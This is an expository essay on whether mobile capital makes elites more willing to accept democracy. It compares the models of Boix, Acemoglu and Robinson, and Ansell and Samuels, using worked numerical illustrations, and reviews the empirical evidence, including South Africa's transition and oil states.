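In the basic model, the rich all own the same kind of asset and all share power. Neither assumption is realistic, and relaxing each one changes the result differently.

Suppose half of the rich in the example are bankers with a σ of 0.2, and the other half are landowners whose wealth is fixed. If the government has to tax everyone at one rate, going above 20 percent drives out the bankers' capital and shrinks the tax base by about a third. The poor could then get at most about 0.43 each, compared with 0.50 at a tax of 20 percent, so they keep the tax at 20 percent. The landowners also get this low rate because the bankers can leave.

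A separate tax on land removes that protection. The bankers have little reason to help pay for repression, so the landowners must pay for it alone. Boix recognized that this could split the rich. He expected workers and a wealthy commercial class to ally against farmers who were less wealthy but easier to tax, and he thought this would explain the divisions between town and country in much of nineteenth-century European politics. The landowners may decide they cannot afford to repress everyone else, or they may fight. In his work on civil war, Boix accepted that more unequal wealth within the elite makes war more likely.

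Some wealth depends on the regime. A businessman whose fortune comes from an import monopoly granted by a dictator cannot take the monopoly abroad. The Cato Institute (2023) reported that unequal wealth among the politically connected goes with less democracy, and that this relationship is weaker where capital is more mobile. But the relationship is tiny even where capital can't move at all.

Ansell and Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratisation*, made a more basic objection. In Boix's model the rich run the dictatorship, so they have no reason to want protection from it. Ansell and Samuels pointed out that many rich people under dictatorships are outsiders, such as mill owners in a country that landed aristocrats govern. The government can take their property, and they have no vote to stop it. On this view, democracy comes when these outsiders grow rich enough to fight for protection from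 the ruling elite, and fear of the poor plays little part.

Ansell and Samuels's model has a landed elite, a bourgeoisie and the masses. Under dictatorship, the elite takes a share of what the other two groups earn and gives them nothing in return. The bourgeoisie can rebel, and its chance of winning rises with its income relative to the elite's. If it wins, it sets a tax that everyone pays and spends the money on public goods. When industry grows, the bourgeoisie has more to lose from the elite's demands and a better chance of defeating it, so the elite becomes more likely to concede. But industrial growth also raises income inequality, because the bourgeoisie receives most of the gains. Ansell and Samuels therefore predict that income inequality makes democracy more likely, the opposite of Boix's prediction. They agree with him that unequal ownership of land makes democracy less likely.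 However, *Landowners and Democracy*, an article in *World Politics*, notes that both studies used the prevalence of family farms as their measure and did not directly measure whether a landed elite existed.

Ansell and Samuels compare income inequality in China in 1880 and in Britain in 1867, the year of a major extension of the vote. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has it all, was only 0.24 in China, where almost everyone was poor, and 0.51 in Britain. Sweden's rose from 0.44 to 0.49 in the late nineteenth century, and the country held its first democratic election in 1911. These cases are hard to reconcile with the claim that income equality brings democracy, but they are much less of a problem for the claim about mobility, since British wealth in 1867 was surely more mobile than Chinese wealth in 1880.

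If Ansell and Samuels are right, though, mobility has a second effect that Boix's model leaves out. A mill owner who can move her capital at a loss of 20 percent never has to lose more than that to either a greedy dictator or a majority of voters, so she can put up with both. The newly rich who cannot leave have the strongest reason to fight for protection from a dictator. Mobile owners may therefore accept democracy readily without doing much to bring it about.

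### Whether the threat has to be believed

In the model, everyone knows σ, but real voters don't, and owners have a reason to exaggerate how easily they could leave. If voters think σ is 0.1 when it is 0.2, they set the tax at 10 percent and get 0.45 each instead of 0.50.

If voters ignore the threat and set the tax at 60 percent, the rich move their capital abroad and the poor can only tax one another. Because taxation is wasteful, the poor end up with less than the 0.40 they had under dictatorship. Each rich person loses at most 0.68, the fifth of 3.4 that disappears in the move. This is less than the cost of repression, so the rich in this example would accept elections even if they expected voters to ignore the threat.

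The tax rate the rich will tolerate also depends on what they give up by leaving. Boix assumed that an owner who moves capital abroad still receives a share of the revenue at home, which makes sense if the owner stays behind. If leaving meant giving up that share, the rich in the example would accept a tax of about 27 percent instead of 20. Boix noted that this change would complicate the algebra slightly without affecting his conclusions.

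The rich do need to believe that they will still be able to leave after the election. A new majority might forbid them to take their money out, because the poor get 0.58 each when the rich cannot leave and 0.50 when they can. If the rich expect this, they will treat their wealth as fixed when they decide whether to allow elections, even if they could easily move it today, and they will choose repression. They could instead move the money before the first vote. In the example, that would cost each of them 0.68, which is more than the tax they would pay if they trusted the new government but less than the cost of keeping the old government.

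## How does opening to foreign capital change the choice between repression and democracy?

In Boix's model, the rich compare the taxes they would pay in a democracy with the cost of repression. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, by Acemoglu and Robinson, the elite considers repression or democracy because the poor majority, called the citizens, can sometimes threaten a revolution that would take everything the elite owns. The elite can respond with force, or it can offer the citizens money and stay in power. Such an offer would usually cost it less than democracy, so the book has to explain why an elite would ever give up power.

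### Why a promise isn't enough

Citizens' power to revolt comes and goes. A lost war or a depression brings crowds into the streets, but once they go home the elite can take back whatever it promised. The citizens may therefore reject an offer that would satisfy them if they trusted it, and hold out for the vote. J. R. Stephens, a Chartist who campaigned for working men's votes in Britain, called universal suffrage "a knife and fork question, a bread and cheese question". He demanded the vote as well as food because food alone would bring only temporary relief.

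Coups can overthrow democracies, so the vote is not a perfect guarantee either. In the chapter *Our Argument*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2005) reply that people invest in democracy once they have it. Parties and trade unions build organizations that would be worth much less without elections, and their members are already organized to defend democracy. British parties, for example, built national networks of clubs and organizers only after the reform of 1867. This is a better explanation of why old democracies last than of why citizens would trust a new one, in which nobody has made these investments yet.

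In this model, citizens need the vote when they are strong now but expect to be weak later. Oddly, if they could threaten revolution every year, they wouldn't need it, because the elite would have to pay them every year. The rich have trouble promising to keep taxes high, whereas in Boix's model the poor had trouble promising to keep them low.

This illustration puts invented numbers into Acemoglu and Robinson's equations. The elite is 10 percent of the population and receives half of all income. Average income is 1, so a citizen has 0.56 and a member of the elite has 5. As in the illustration of Boix's model, a tax of τ wastes τ²/2 per person. The citizens want a tax of 44 percent. A revolution would destroy 45 percent of the economy and leave the elite with nothing. Repression always succeeds but destroys 40 percent of the elite's assets. If the elite promises redistribution, it has an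 even chance of being able to break its word.

| | Each citizen gets | Each member of the elite gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.56 | 5.00 |
| Revolution | 0.61 | 0 |
| Promise of a 44% tax | 0.60 | 4.06 |
| Repression | 0.43 | 3.87 |
| Democracy with a 44% tax | 0.65 | 3.12 |

The citizens would gain from a revolution, and even the elite's most generous promise of redistribution is worth slightly less to them than a revolution. Getting the vote would satisfy them. The elite would gladly redistribute if the citizens believed its promise, but they don't, so it has to choose between repression and democracy, and it chooses repression.

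Repression destroys 40 percent of the elite's assets but only 23 percent of its income, because the surviving assets are scarcer and earn more. Workers bear part of the loss, since they have less capital to work with and their wages fall. Let κ be the share of its assets that the elite loses by repressing, δ its share of the population, and θ (now with a new meaning) its share of national income. The elite is indifferent between repression and a democratic tax of τ when

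(1 − κ)^θ = 1 − [τ(θ − δ) + δτ²/2]/θ

The left side is the fraction of its income that the elite keeps if it represses, and the right side is the fraction it keeps in a democracy. With a 44 percent tax, the right side is 0.625, so κ is 0.61. The elite therefore represses if repression would destroy less than 61 percent of its assets.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), published when Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson won the prize, says this way of thinking about political change has become standard in economics and political science. It adds that reformers also have trouble making credible promises. They might offer to compensate the elite for leaving power peacefully, but once the elite has left, the reformers have no reason to pay.

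### Why more equality may not help

Boix expects democracy to become less likely as inequality rises, while Acemoglu and Robinson expect it to become more likely at first and then less likely.

If repression would destroy 70 percent of the elite's assets, the outcome depends on the elite's share of national income. When the share is below 45 percent, citizens would lose more from the destruction caused by a revolution than they would gain by seizing the elite's wealth, so they don't threaten one and the elite keeps power without doing anything. Between 45 and 49 percent, they do threaten revolution, but a promise of redistribution is enough to stop them. Between 49 and about 58 percent, they no longer accept promises, and the elite gives them the vote. Above that, even the vote would give them less than a revolution, so the elite represses. If repression is less destructive, there may be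 no range in which the elite chooses democracy, as is the case when repression destroys 40 percent of its assets.

Acemoglu and Robinson described Boix's model as a simple static version of their own, but the two models give different results for equal societies because they differ on how much a dictator has to spend on soldiers and informers in quiet times. In Boix's basic model, the rich have to pay for repression as long as they stay in power, even if the poor are fairly content, so in an equal society they'd rather hold elections. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the rich pay only when somebody threatens them, so a dictatorship in an equal society costs nothing to maintain.

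In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, low inequality left Singapore's citizens with little reason to challenge the government. South Africa before 1994 was so unequal that the white elite preferred repression, and nineteenth-century Britain lay between the two. These examples illustrate the theory, but the countries differed in many ways besides inequality. South Africa's racial divisions, for instance, may have made repression easier.

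### Landowners and industrialists

The argument so far does not depend on what the elite owns. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a landowning elite will fight democracy harder than an equally rich industrial elite, and they give two main reasons.

Violence damages industry more than farming because a factory depends more on suppliers who deliver on time, customers who trust the product and workers with particular skills. Fighting can break up these relationships even if nobody damages the building. Suppose that repression destroys 30 percent of the value of land and 70 percent of the value of capital. An elite with four-fifths of its wealth in land and the rest in capital would lose 38 percent of its assets, while one with the opposite mix would lose 62 percent. Since the elite in the illustration represses if it would lose less than 61 percent, the landowners would send in the army and the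 industrialists would narrowly give way.

Landowners also pay more tax under democracy than owners of capital do, because they can't move land to avoid a tax. In one version of the model, citizens tax land and capital separately and keep all the proceeds. They raise each tax until a further increase would bring in no more revenue. If the waste from a tax grows with the square of the rate, and is twice as large for capital as for land at any given rate, citizens who tax land at 80 percent will tax capital at 40 percent. An elite that gets three-quarters of its income from land and the rest from capital then pays 70 percent of its income in tax, while one that gets a quarter from land pays 50 percent.

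Landowners may also fear losing the land itself, because a government can divide an estate among the people who already farm it and lose little output. A factory is likely to lose much of its value if the government hands it to people who don't know the business.

Acemoglu and Robinson compare Western Europe with Latin America. Britain and France were largely urban when they moved toward full democracy in the 1870s, and their new voters got social reforms but no general seizure of capital. When British governments later nationalized industries, they compensated the owners. In much of Latin America, the new voters were rural and demanded land. Coups followed in Venezuela in 1948, Guatemala in 1954, Brazil in 1964 and Chile in 1973. These coups are weak evidence for a theory that looks only at conflict inside a country, because land was not the only issue and the United States organized the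 one in Guatemala.

El Salvador is a better example because its elite changed over time. From the 1940s, some of the elite's wealth moved into manufacturing and into cotton, which relied more on machines than coffee did. The newer businesses suffered much heavier losses in the civil war than the old estates, and the owners of those businesses were central to the push for a compromise in the 1980s. This fits the argument about the cost of violence, but it is weaker evidence about taxes, because an industrialist could have wanted peace without expecting to pay lower taxes than a coffee planter.

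### Capital coming in

If industrialists are more willing than landowners to accept democracy, opening the country to foreign finance might make them even more willing. Acemoglu and Robinson consider two ways this could happen: foreigners may bring capital in, and local owners may become able to take theirs out.

A poor country typically has many workers and little capital, so wages are low and capital earns a high return. When the country opens, foreigners invest until the return falls to the world level. With more equipment, workers become more productive and their wages rise. Local owners of capital earn less because they now have competition.

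Suppose the elite in the illustration owns only capital, and foreign investment increases capital per worker by 44 percent. Wages rise by a fifth, so a citizen now earns 0.67. The return on capital falls by a sixth, so a member of the elite earns 4.17 instead of 5. With less inequality, the citizens would vote for a tax of only 34 percent.

The elite also loses more from repression. In a closed economy, it recovers part of its loss because its surviving assets earn more. In an open one, foreigners bring in capital to replace whatever repression destroys, so the return stays at the world level and the elite bears the whole loss. With both changes, the elite represses only if that would destroy less than 27 percent of its assets, compared with 61 percent before. Acemoglu and Robinson assume for simplicity that foreign capital is neither taxed nor damaged.

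An elite facing a loss of 40 percent would therefore prefer democracy to repression. But in the illustration, the citizens stop threatening revolution because it would give each of them 0.62, less than the 0.67 they now earn. The elite stays in power without repression, and the citizens are better paid but still have no vote. Acemoglu and Robinson recognize that greater equality can keep a dictatorship in place, although they doubt that this is what usually happens. Their conclusion that capital inflows lead to democracy depends on the assumption that the threat of revolution continues.

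In the illustration, it would continue if rebels could also seize the foreigners' capital. A revolution would then give each citizen 0.73. Foreign investment can therefore make citizens more content while also increasing what they could gain from a revolution.

Wages may not catch up with the incomes of the rich in any case. Acemoglu and Robinson note that inequality rose in many developing countries that opened to trade in the decades before they wrote. A common explanation is that these countries imported machines that mainly helped skilled workers. If foreign investors bring similar machines, the least educated citizens may gain little.

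### Capital able to leave

Acemoglu and Robinson think the more important effect of financial integration may be that local owners can move their wealth abroad. Before the country opens, an owner who faces a high tax can spend the money or hide it in an informal business. Afterwards the owner can send it to Panama or the Cayman Islands. This sets the same kind of limit on taxes as in Boix's model. The highest tax that keeps capital at home satisfies

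(1 − τ) × home return = return abroad

If capital earns 10 percent at home and 8 percent abroad after any foreign tax, σ is 0.2 and the limit on the tax is 20 percent. The citizens set the tax at that limit, although they would prefer 44 percent.

Putting 0.2 into the earlier equation for τ raises the share of its income the elite keeps in a democracy from 0.625 to 0.836. The elite now represses only if repression would destroy less than 30 percent of its assets. In the illustration it would destroy 40 percent, so the elite does not repress.

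| | Closed economy | Capital can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Tax in a democracy | 44% | 20% |
| Elite represses if it would lose less than | 61% of its assets | 30% of its assets |
| Elite member's income under repression | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| Elite member's income in a democracy | 3.12 | 4.18 |
| What the elite chooses | Repression | Democracy |
| Each citizen's resulting income | 0.43 | 0.62 |

Opening the economy turns repression into democracy, and, as in Boix's model, the citizens gain from a limit on their own power to tax.

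Unlike an inflow of foreign capital, the elite's ability to move money abroad doesn't change wages in this version of the model, so a revolution would still give the citizens 0.61 and they remain as ready to revolt as before. The elite's promises would be worth even less than they were, because the elite can't credibly offer a tax that would drive its own members' money abroad.

But the model assumes that a revolution always leaves the elite with nothing, even though it accounts for how mobility protects wealth from taxes. This assumption is hard to reconcile with wealth that can be moved to Panama. If owners could get some of it out in time, rebels would gain less and the elite would lose less, so both sides would have less reason to treat democracy as the way to avoid a revolution.

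The two effects of opening may also interfere with each other. The citizens in the illustration can tax capital at 20 percent only because it earns more at home than abroad. If foreign investment reduced the home return from 10 percent to 8, any tax would make local owners want to move their capital abroad. Acemoglu and Robinson avoid this problem by ruling out capital flight when they consider inflows and holding the home return fixed when they consider flight. A country that opened completely would have higher wages but might be unable to tax capital at all.

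### Keeping the army in its barracks

The same comparison determines whether a democracy survives. During a crisis the elite may have the chance to stage a coup, which would destroy some of its assets but end redistribution. The citizens can offer to cut taxes, but they can raise them again once the danger of a coup has passed, so the elite has the same reason to distrust the citizens that the citizens had to distrust the elite.

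Suppose that there is an even chance the voters will be able to go back on a tax cut. The outcome then depends on how much of the elite's wealth a coup would destroy:

| Assets a coup would destroy | Closed economy | Capital flight limits the tax to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Coup | Coup |
| 25% | Coup | Citizens prevent a coup by cutting taxes |
| 40% | Citizens prevent a coup by cutting taxes | No coup, and no need for a tax cut |
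| 65% | No coup, and no need for a tax cut | No coup, and no need for a tax cut |

If a coup would destroy 40 percent, the citizens in the closed economy have to promise a tax of about 9 percent to prevent it. Half the time they later raise the tax to 44 percent, and each ends up with 0.62 on average. With capital flight, the tax stays at 20 percent and each citizen also gets 0.62. The citizens lose almost nothing here from the ability of the rich to leave, because the threat of a coup was already holding taxes down.

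Capital inflows also make coups less attractive, because they reduce inequality and leave the elite to bear all the damage a coup causes. Citizens in a democracy already have the vote, so the objection that contented citizens might stop demanding it doesn't apply. Inflows are therefore a stronger explanation of why democracies last than of how they begin.

### When opening has the opposite effect

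Acemoglu and Robinson warn that their results could reverse in countries with abundant land. Trade raises the price of whatever a country has in plenty. In a country with many workers, that means higher wages, but in Argentina or Chile at the start of the twentieth century it meant higher rents for landowners. This gave the elite more reason to repress, because it grew richer compared with everyone else and held more of its wealth in land, which democracies tax most heavily.

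This warning concerns trade in goods. In the model, foreign capital reduces land rents because capital and land can substitute for each other, but outside the model it might well raise them. For example, a foreign company that builds a railway from the wheat fields to the port makes the fields more valuable, and their owners can't take them abroad to escape a tax. Such a country could receive a lot of foreign capital while its elite became more hostile to democracy.

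They also warn that opening may limit taxes so much that democracy gives the citizens nothing. The citizens would then have reason to prefer revolution even if they had the vote, and the elite would go back to repression because elections could no longer keep the peace.

In the illustration, a revolution would give each citizen 0.61, and democracy can match that only with a tax of at least 15 percent. The elite would lose 40 percent of its assets by repressing, so it accepts a tax of up to 27 percent. It therefore gives up power only if the threat of capital flight keeps the tax between 15 and 27 percent. If capital is less mobile, the tax would be higher and the elite would choose repression, and if capital is more mobile, the tax would be too low to prevent a revolution. In Boix's basic model, by contrast, more mobility always makes the rich more willing to hold elections.

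The lower limit of 15 percent takes only income into account. Citizens may also want the vote because it protects them from arbitrary arrest or gives them a say over schools and policing, so they might accept a democracy that taxed the rich less than this.

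## Have countries with mobile wealth become more democratic?

Testing these models directly would require knowing σ for all of a country's wealth, which nobody has measured. Researchers have instead used proxies, such as oil exports, family farms, years of schooling and legal restrictions on moving money.

### Boix's indirect measures

Boix ran one set of tests on the years 1950 to 1990. For each country, he calculated how much of the previous five years it had spent as a democracy, then looked at how this varied with income, inequality and several rough indicators of the mobility of wealth. Few countries had usable figures on inequality, and even in the 1980s, the best-documented decade, the sample included only a little over fifty.

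Inequality had the effect he expected. In a country with the sample's median income, about $2,000 a head, the predicted chance of a stable democracy was 49 percent if incomes were very equal (a Gini coefficient of 0.2) and 29 percent if they were extremely unequal (0.7). The results for mobility were less consistent.

| Indicator | Why it might reflect mobility | Result | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
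| Agriculture's share of the economy | Land can't leave | No effect | None needed |
| Oil's share of exports | Oil fields can't leave | Less democracy | Oil money lets rulers buy support without taxing anyone |
| Concentration of production in a few sectors | Owners have fewer other uses for their capital | No clear effect on its own | None needed |
| Average years of schooling | Skill travels with its owner | More democracy in one version, no clear effect in another | Educated citizens may demand the vote |

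A country that exported only oil scored 0.12 lower on a 0-to-1 democracy scale than a similar country that exported none. Six fewer years of schooling was associated with a gap of about the same size. Agriculture's share, the indicator closest to the theory, made no difference to the score.

In *What Causes Democratization?*, Geddes gave the other explanations for the oil and schooling results. She thought Boix's argument was plausible but his evidence inconclusive, and noted that a sample ending in 1990 misses most of Africa's transitions to democracy, many of them in poor countries.

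Boix's other panel runs from 1850 to 1980, so it includes the years when most of Western Europe became democratic. Very few figures on income inequality exist for that period, so, as Boix and Stokes explain, he used the share of farmland in family farms instead. A farm counted only if the family owned it and it employed no more than four people, including relatives. After 1950, when both figures are available, this share has a correlation of −0.66 with the Gini coefficient, so it accounts for a bit less than half of the variation in inequality. It doesn't measure mobility, because farmland can't be moved, whether it belongs to a family farm or a plantation.

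This panel's closest measure of mobility is the average of the percentage of people living outside agriculture and the percentage living in towns of at least 20,000. Where this average was below 25 percent, a dictatorship had less than a 1 percent chance of becoming democratic in a given year. Where it was above 75 percent, the chance was about 10 percent. If those chances stayed constant for twenty years, a dictatorship would have at most an 18 percent chance of becoming a democracy at the lower level and about an 88 percent chance at the higher level.

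That is a large difference, but mobility may not explain it, since heavy industry is nearly as hard to move as land. Industrial workers can also organize more easily than scattered farm laborers, which makes them harder to repress. Boix's theory predicts more democracy in either case, so the result supports the theory as a whole but doesn't show that mobility mattered much.

The panel gives clearer support to Boix's claim that either equality or mobility can be enough to protect a democracy. In poor and very unequal countries, a democracy had up to a 20 percent chance of collapsing in any given year. The danger disappeared where families owned most of the land, as in Norway and Canada, and also where the economy had industrialized, even if property remained unequal. But as Geddes pointed out, a larger share of family farms slightly reduced the chance of a transition to democracy, contrary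 to what Boix expected.

Boix and Stokes found another pattern that might involve mobility. About 90 percent of countries with incomes above $4,000 were democracies before 1950, but only half were afterwards. They suggest that the early developers were more equal than later ones at the same income, and they show that the early developers had more family farms and higher literacy. Widespread restrictions on capital movements between the 1930s and the 1970s may also help explain the pattern, since they would have made the rich easier to tax and more afraid of elections. A test of this explanation would have to include the restrictions themselves.

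### Elites with foreign portfolios

*The Economic Origins of Democracy Reconsidered* (Freeman and Quinn, 2012) examines whether inequality affected financially open and closed autocracies differently after the Second World War. It measures openness with an index Quinn had already built, which scores how freely each country's rules let capital in and out, based on the International Monetary Fund's yearly reports on exchange restrictions.

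Their argument goes beyond the threat to leave. In an open economy, members of the elite can buy foreign shares and sell some of their property to foreigners. They then have less to lose from a new government at home. They also have less in common with one another, so they find it harder to organize against democracy. Even land may acquire a foreign owner or a new use.

Changing the earlier illustration of Boix's model, in which wealth was fixed, shows how much this could matter. In that example, a 60 percent tax would have cost each rich person 1.62, so the rich chose repression, which cost only 1. Suppose instead that each of them had sold half of their property to foreigners at full value and invested the money abroad. Voters would still choose a 60 percent tax, but foreigners would pay part of it. Each rich person would lose only 0.60, so the rich would accept democracy.

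Each poor person gets 0.58 here, compared with 0.50 when the rich could threaten to leave and so held the tax down to 20 percent. The poor do better because the property is still in the country, where the government can tax it. The weak point is the assumption that the rich can sell at full value, since foreign buyers who foresee the tax will pay much less. To avoid that loss, the rich have to diversify before anyone expects democracy.

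The result also depends on how much repression costs the elite. In Boix's model the cost is fixed, whatever the rich own. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model repression destroys part of the elite's assets, so an elite that has moved half of its wealth abroad also has less to lose from sending in the army. In the earlier illustration of their closed economy, a half-diversified member of the elite would lose 0.77 from democracy and 0.57 from repression, and so would still choose repression. Freeman and Quinn's point about organization would then have to explain more of the result.

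A simplified version of their kind of test, leaving out control variables, is

change in democracy = *a* + *b*₁*I* + *b*₂*I*² + *F*(*c*₀ + *c*₁*I* + *c*₂*I*²)

where *I* is inequality and *F* is financial openness. In a completely closed country *F* is zero, and only the first three terms matter. If *b*₁ is positive and *b*₂ is negative, democratization becomes more likely as inequality rises from a low level, then less likely as it rises further. The terms multiplied by *F* allow the curve to have a different shape in an open country.

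Freeman and Quinn found that closed autocracies were most likely to democratize at middling levels of inequality, as Acemoglu and Robinson would predict. Open autocracies were more likely to democratize the more unequal they were. One reading is that inequality gives citizens a reason to demand change in both kinds of country, but only elites in closed autocracies have enough at stake to resist when inequality is extreme.

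This is the best cross-country evidence that financial openness matters, but it doesn't fit Boix's original theory exactly. He expected mobility to make inequality less of an obstacle to democracy, and did not expect inequality to help. It is also little evidence of whether elites behaved as the argument requires, because the openness index measures only what the rules allowed, not what a general's family had in a foreign account or whether the general thought about it when deciding whether to hold elections.

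Their finding could also explain why other researchers got weak results. A test that leaves out openness averages countries where inequality eventually hinders democracy with countries where it doesn't, so it may show no effect.

### Do the rich fear the voters?

If taxes aren't the reason the rich resist democracy, being able to escape taxes won't change their minds. Tests of whether inequality affects democratization are therefore relevant to the argument about mobile wealth, even when they don't measure mobility.

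Christian Houle (2009) studied 1960 to 2000, measuring inequality by the share of industrial income that went to owners of capital instead of workers. He found that inequality made existing democracies more likely to collapse but had no net effect on whether dictatorships became democratic. He argued that inequality gives the poor more reason to demand democracy but also gives the rich more reason to prevent it. Houle's findings resemble Boix's results for family farms, which protected democracies but did little to create them.

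Geddes noted a further problem for Boix, who expects the rich in equal countries to accept elections. Among dictatorships after the Second World War, excluding monarchies, those that lasted longest had more equal incomes than those that fell quickly. This pattern does fit Acemoglu and Robinson's account of equal countries.

In *Inequality and Regime Change*, Haggard and Kaufman examined regime transitions case by case because they thought statistical work on inequality and regimes had given mixed results. They found that between 1980 and 2000, elites and the masses fought over distribution in just over half of the transitions to democracy and less than a third of the reversals of democracy. Many of the transitions that involved such conflict happened in very unequal countries.

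These counts are more damaging to Acemoglu and Robinson's theory than to Boix's, because theirs requires somebody to threaten a revolution. In Boix's model, rich people who can leave may decide that soldiers cost more than taxes, and a historian might find no conflict to record. But that defense makes the theory hard to test, because both conflict and its absence would count as evidence for it. And in Eastern Europe, the Soviet Union's decision in 1989 not to send troops explains more than any calculation about taxes.

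Ansell and Samuels argued that newly rich outsiders want protection from the state, and they also tested their account statistically. They found that unequal land ownership made democratization less likely and unequal incomes made it more likely. The income result agrees with Freeman and Quinn's finding for open autocracies, but not with their finding that closed autocracies were most likely to democratize at middling levels of inequality.

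Geddes suggested that both kinds of theory may be right in different places. Theories about a rich class protecting its property from the poor fit nineteenth-century Western Europe and much of Latin America reasonably well. In many African, Middle Eastern and Eastern European dictatorships, the rulers became rich by ruling. If they left office, they would lose their main source of income, even if they could easily move the money they had already made.

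*Landowners and Democracy* studies landowners, who should have feared democracy most because they could not move their wealth. Its measure, which starts in 1930, is how far each country's agriculture depended on large landowners with many laborers. These landowners held democracy back for much of the century, but from about the 1970s the relationship began to reverse. Land was still immobile, but how well each kind of government protected it had changed. Dictators had shown that they could redistribute land too, and insurgencies were expensive, so a democracy with strong courts and a constitution could look like the safer choice.

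Whether voters take much from the rich is a separate question. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) compared countries that became democratic with those that didn't, across 184 countries from 1960 to 2010. In the long run, democracy raised tax revenue as a share of national income by about 16 percent, for example from 20 percent of national income to about 23 percent. The paper found no reliable effect on inequality.

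The modest rise in taxes doesn't show that fear of redistribution was unimportant, even though an elite would hardly fight a civil war over three percent of national income. The countries that became democracies may be the ones whose elites expected to lose little, either because they could leave or because they could control the new government by other means. Elites that expected to lose a great deal may have prevented the transition, so their countries would not appear among the new democracies. The modest rise does count against the idea that voters routinely take whatever they can. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that inequality tended to rise after democratization where land ownership was very unequal, which they interpret as a sign that landed elites partly captured the new democracies.

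Newer work has not settled whether inequality affects democracy. Ansell and Samuels (2018) examined more than 100 countries since 1960 and found no evidence, on any of the usual measures, that inequality makes democracy work less well. Eli Rau and Susan Stokes reported in 2025 that elected leaders were more likely to erode democracy in unequal countries. A working paper from the same year, described in the blog post *Does inequality undermine democracy?*, found no discernible net effect of inequality on democracy.

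These disagreements arise partly because researchers study different outcomes. The theories of Boix and of Acemoglu and Robinson are about a landed elite calling in the army, not a president packing the courts. Researchers also seldom compare the rival theories. Aleman and Yang pointed out that a leading study of development and democracy had left out both inequality and capital mobility.

### South Africa

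South Africa's government negotiated the end of its own rule between 1990 and 1994, although the country's extreme inequality should have made it one of the least likely to become democratic peacefully. A white minority that owned most of the wealth was giving the vote to a black majority that owned very little.

Bedasso thinks mobile wealth made this easier. In his account, sanctions and lost foreign investment had been raising the cost of repression since the 1970s, while more schooling made black South Africans better able to organize. Over the same period, the wealth of Afrikaners, the white group that dominated the government, became more diverse and easier to move, and international finance was opening up. But mining still made up enough of the economy that the rich could not all leave.

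His model has a formula for when leaving becomes a serious threat. Let φ be the share of its capital that the elite would have to leave behind. With the same notation and the same cost of taxation as in the illustration of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the elite prefers to leave a democracy when φ is below

φ* = [τ(θ − δ) + δτ²/2]/θ

The right side is the share of its income that the elite loses to the tax. With the earlier numbers and a 44 percent tax, φ* is 0.375, so the elite threatens to leave only if it can take more than about 62 percent of its capital.

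Reducing Bedasso's model to a single period gives three possible outcomes:

| Share of capital left behind | What the citizens do | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Cut the tax from 44% to 24% | Stays |
| 36% | Refuse a tax cut, because they gain more by taking over what is left | Leaves |
| 50% | Keep the tax at 44% | Stays |

In the full model, an elite that can take nearly everything may leave even if the citizens offer a tax cut, because the citizens can't promise to keep taxes low later, when conditions abroad might make it harder to leave. Bedasso therefore argues that South Africa benefited from having wealth that was only partly mobile. The country had neither a coup nor a mass departure of money and people in the two decades after 1994, but he set out to explain that outcome, so it isn't an independent test of his argument. He also has no direct measurement showing that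 φ was in the right range.

A comparison among white South Africans is more informative. Many business leaders wanted negotiations early. In September 1985, soon after foreign banks stopped renewing South Africa's loans, a group led by the chairman of the mining company Anglo American flew to Zambia to meet the exiled African National Congress. Many white farmers instead supported the Conservative Party, which opposed the reforms. In a 1992 referendum, 69 percent of white voters supported continuing the negotiations. Only one of the fifteen regions, around Pietersburg in the rural north, voted no.

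A theory of mobile and fixed wealth would predict this, but the details fit it less well. Anglo American's gold mines were as immobile as any farm. Exchange controls also kept South African companies from moving profits abroad freely, which is partly why Anglo American had bought so many other businesses at home. The people who went to Zambia generally could not easily leave South Africa for good.

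Elisabeth Wood (2001) explains their behavior better. She argues that strikes and uprisings made business less profitable and discouraged investment until many owners preferred a settlement to more repression. Such unrest hurts a mine or factory that needs thousands of workers every day more than it hurts a farm, whether or not the mine or factory can move. Ansell and Samuels's argument may also apply, since English-speaking business owners had grown rich under a government that mainly represented other people.

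The exit of foreign banks did the most visible damage, raising the cost of apartheid for owners who couldn't leave. Capital flight was therefore important, but more as a punishment for the existing regime than as protection against the next one.

### Oil states

Oil is the most common example of fixed wealth that keeps a country undemocratic. According to Boix, a country with an income above $8,000 and no oil exports had at least an 80 percent chance of being a democracy between 1950 and 1990. If oil brought in half or more of its export revenue, the chance was 30 percent. Boix attributed the gap to oil's immobility.

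Boix and Stokes used the same idea to defend the link between development and democracy. Outside the Soviet bloc, raising a dictatorship's income from $1,000 to $12,000 increased its yearly chance of becoming democratic from 7 to 21 percent. When they also excluded oil producers, the chance rose from 6 to 33 percent. Something about oil states clearly weakened the effect of income, but excluding them can't show what. The 33 percent is also a prediction for very rich dictatorships, and few of those remained in the sample.

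High income may be a misleading sign of development in oil states, because oil can make a country rich while its schools and businesses remain like those of a much poorer one. Geddes cites work by Michael Herb, who replaced national income with a measure that excludes the effect of oil. On that measure, oil states followed the same pattern as other countries, and dependence on oil revenue had no separate effect.

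Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) objected to comparing oil states with other countries. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there, so comparing it with Denmark doesn't show what oil did to it. Haber and Menaldo compared countries with their own pasts, using records that sometimes went back to the nineteenth century, and with neighbors that had little oil. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and that in some of their tests countries became more democratic.

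Boix's theory should predict a decline in democracy after an oil discovery, because the discovery raises the share of a country's wealth that can't leave. Haber and Menaldo's result is therefore a serious problem for the theory. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil's harmful effect appears in the same data from about the 1970s, when governments took control of their oil from foreign companies.

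If they are right, the immobility of oil can't be a sufficient explanation, since oil was just as immobile in 1950. The difference was who received the money. Boix could answer that local rulers had less to protect while foreigners owned the wells. But the timing fits the simpler explanation that rulers used the oil money to buy support at least as well.

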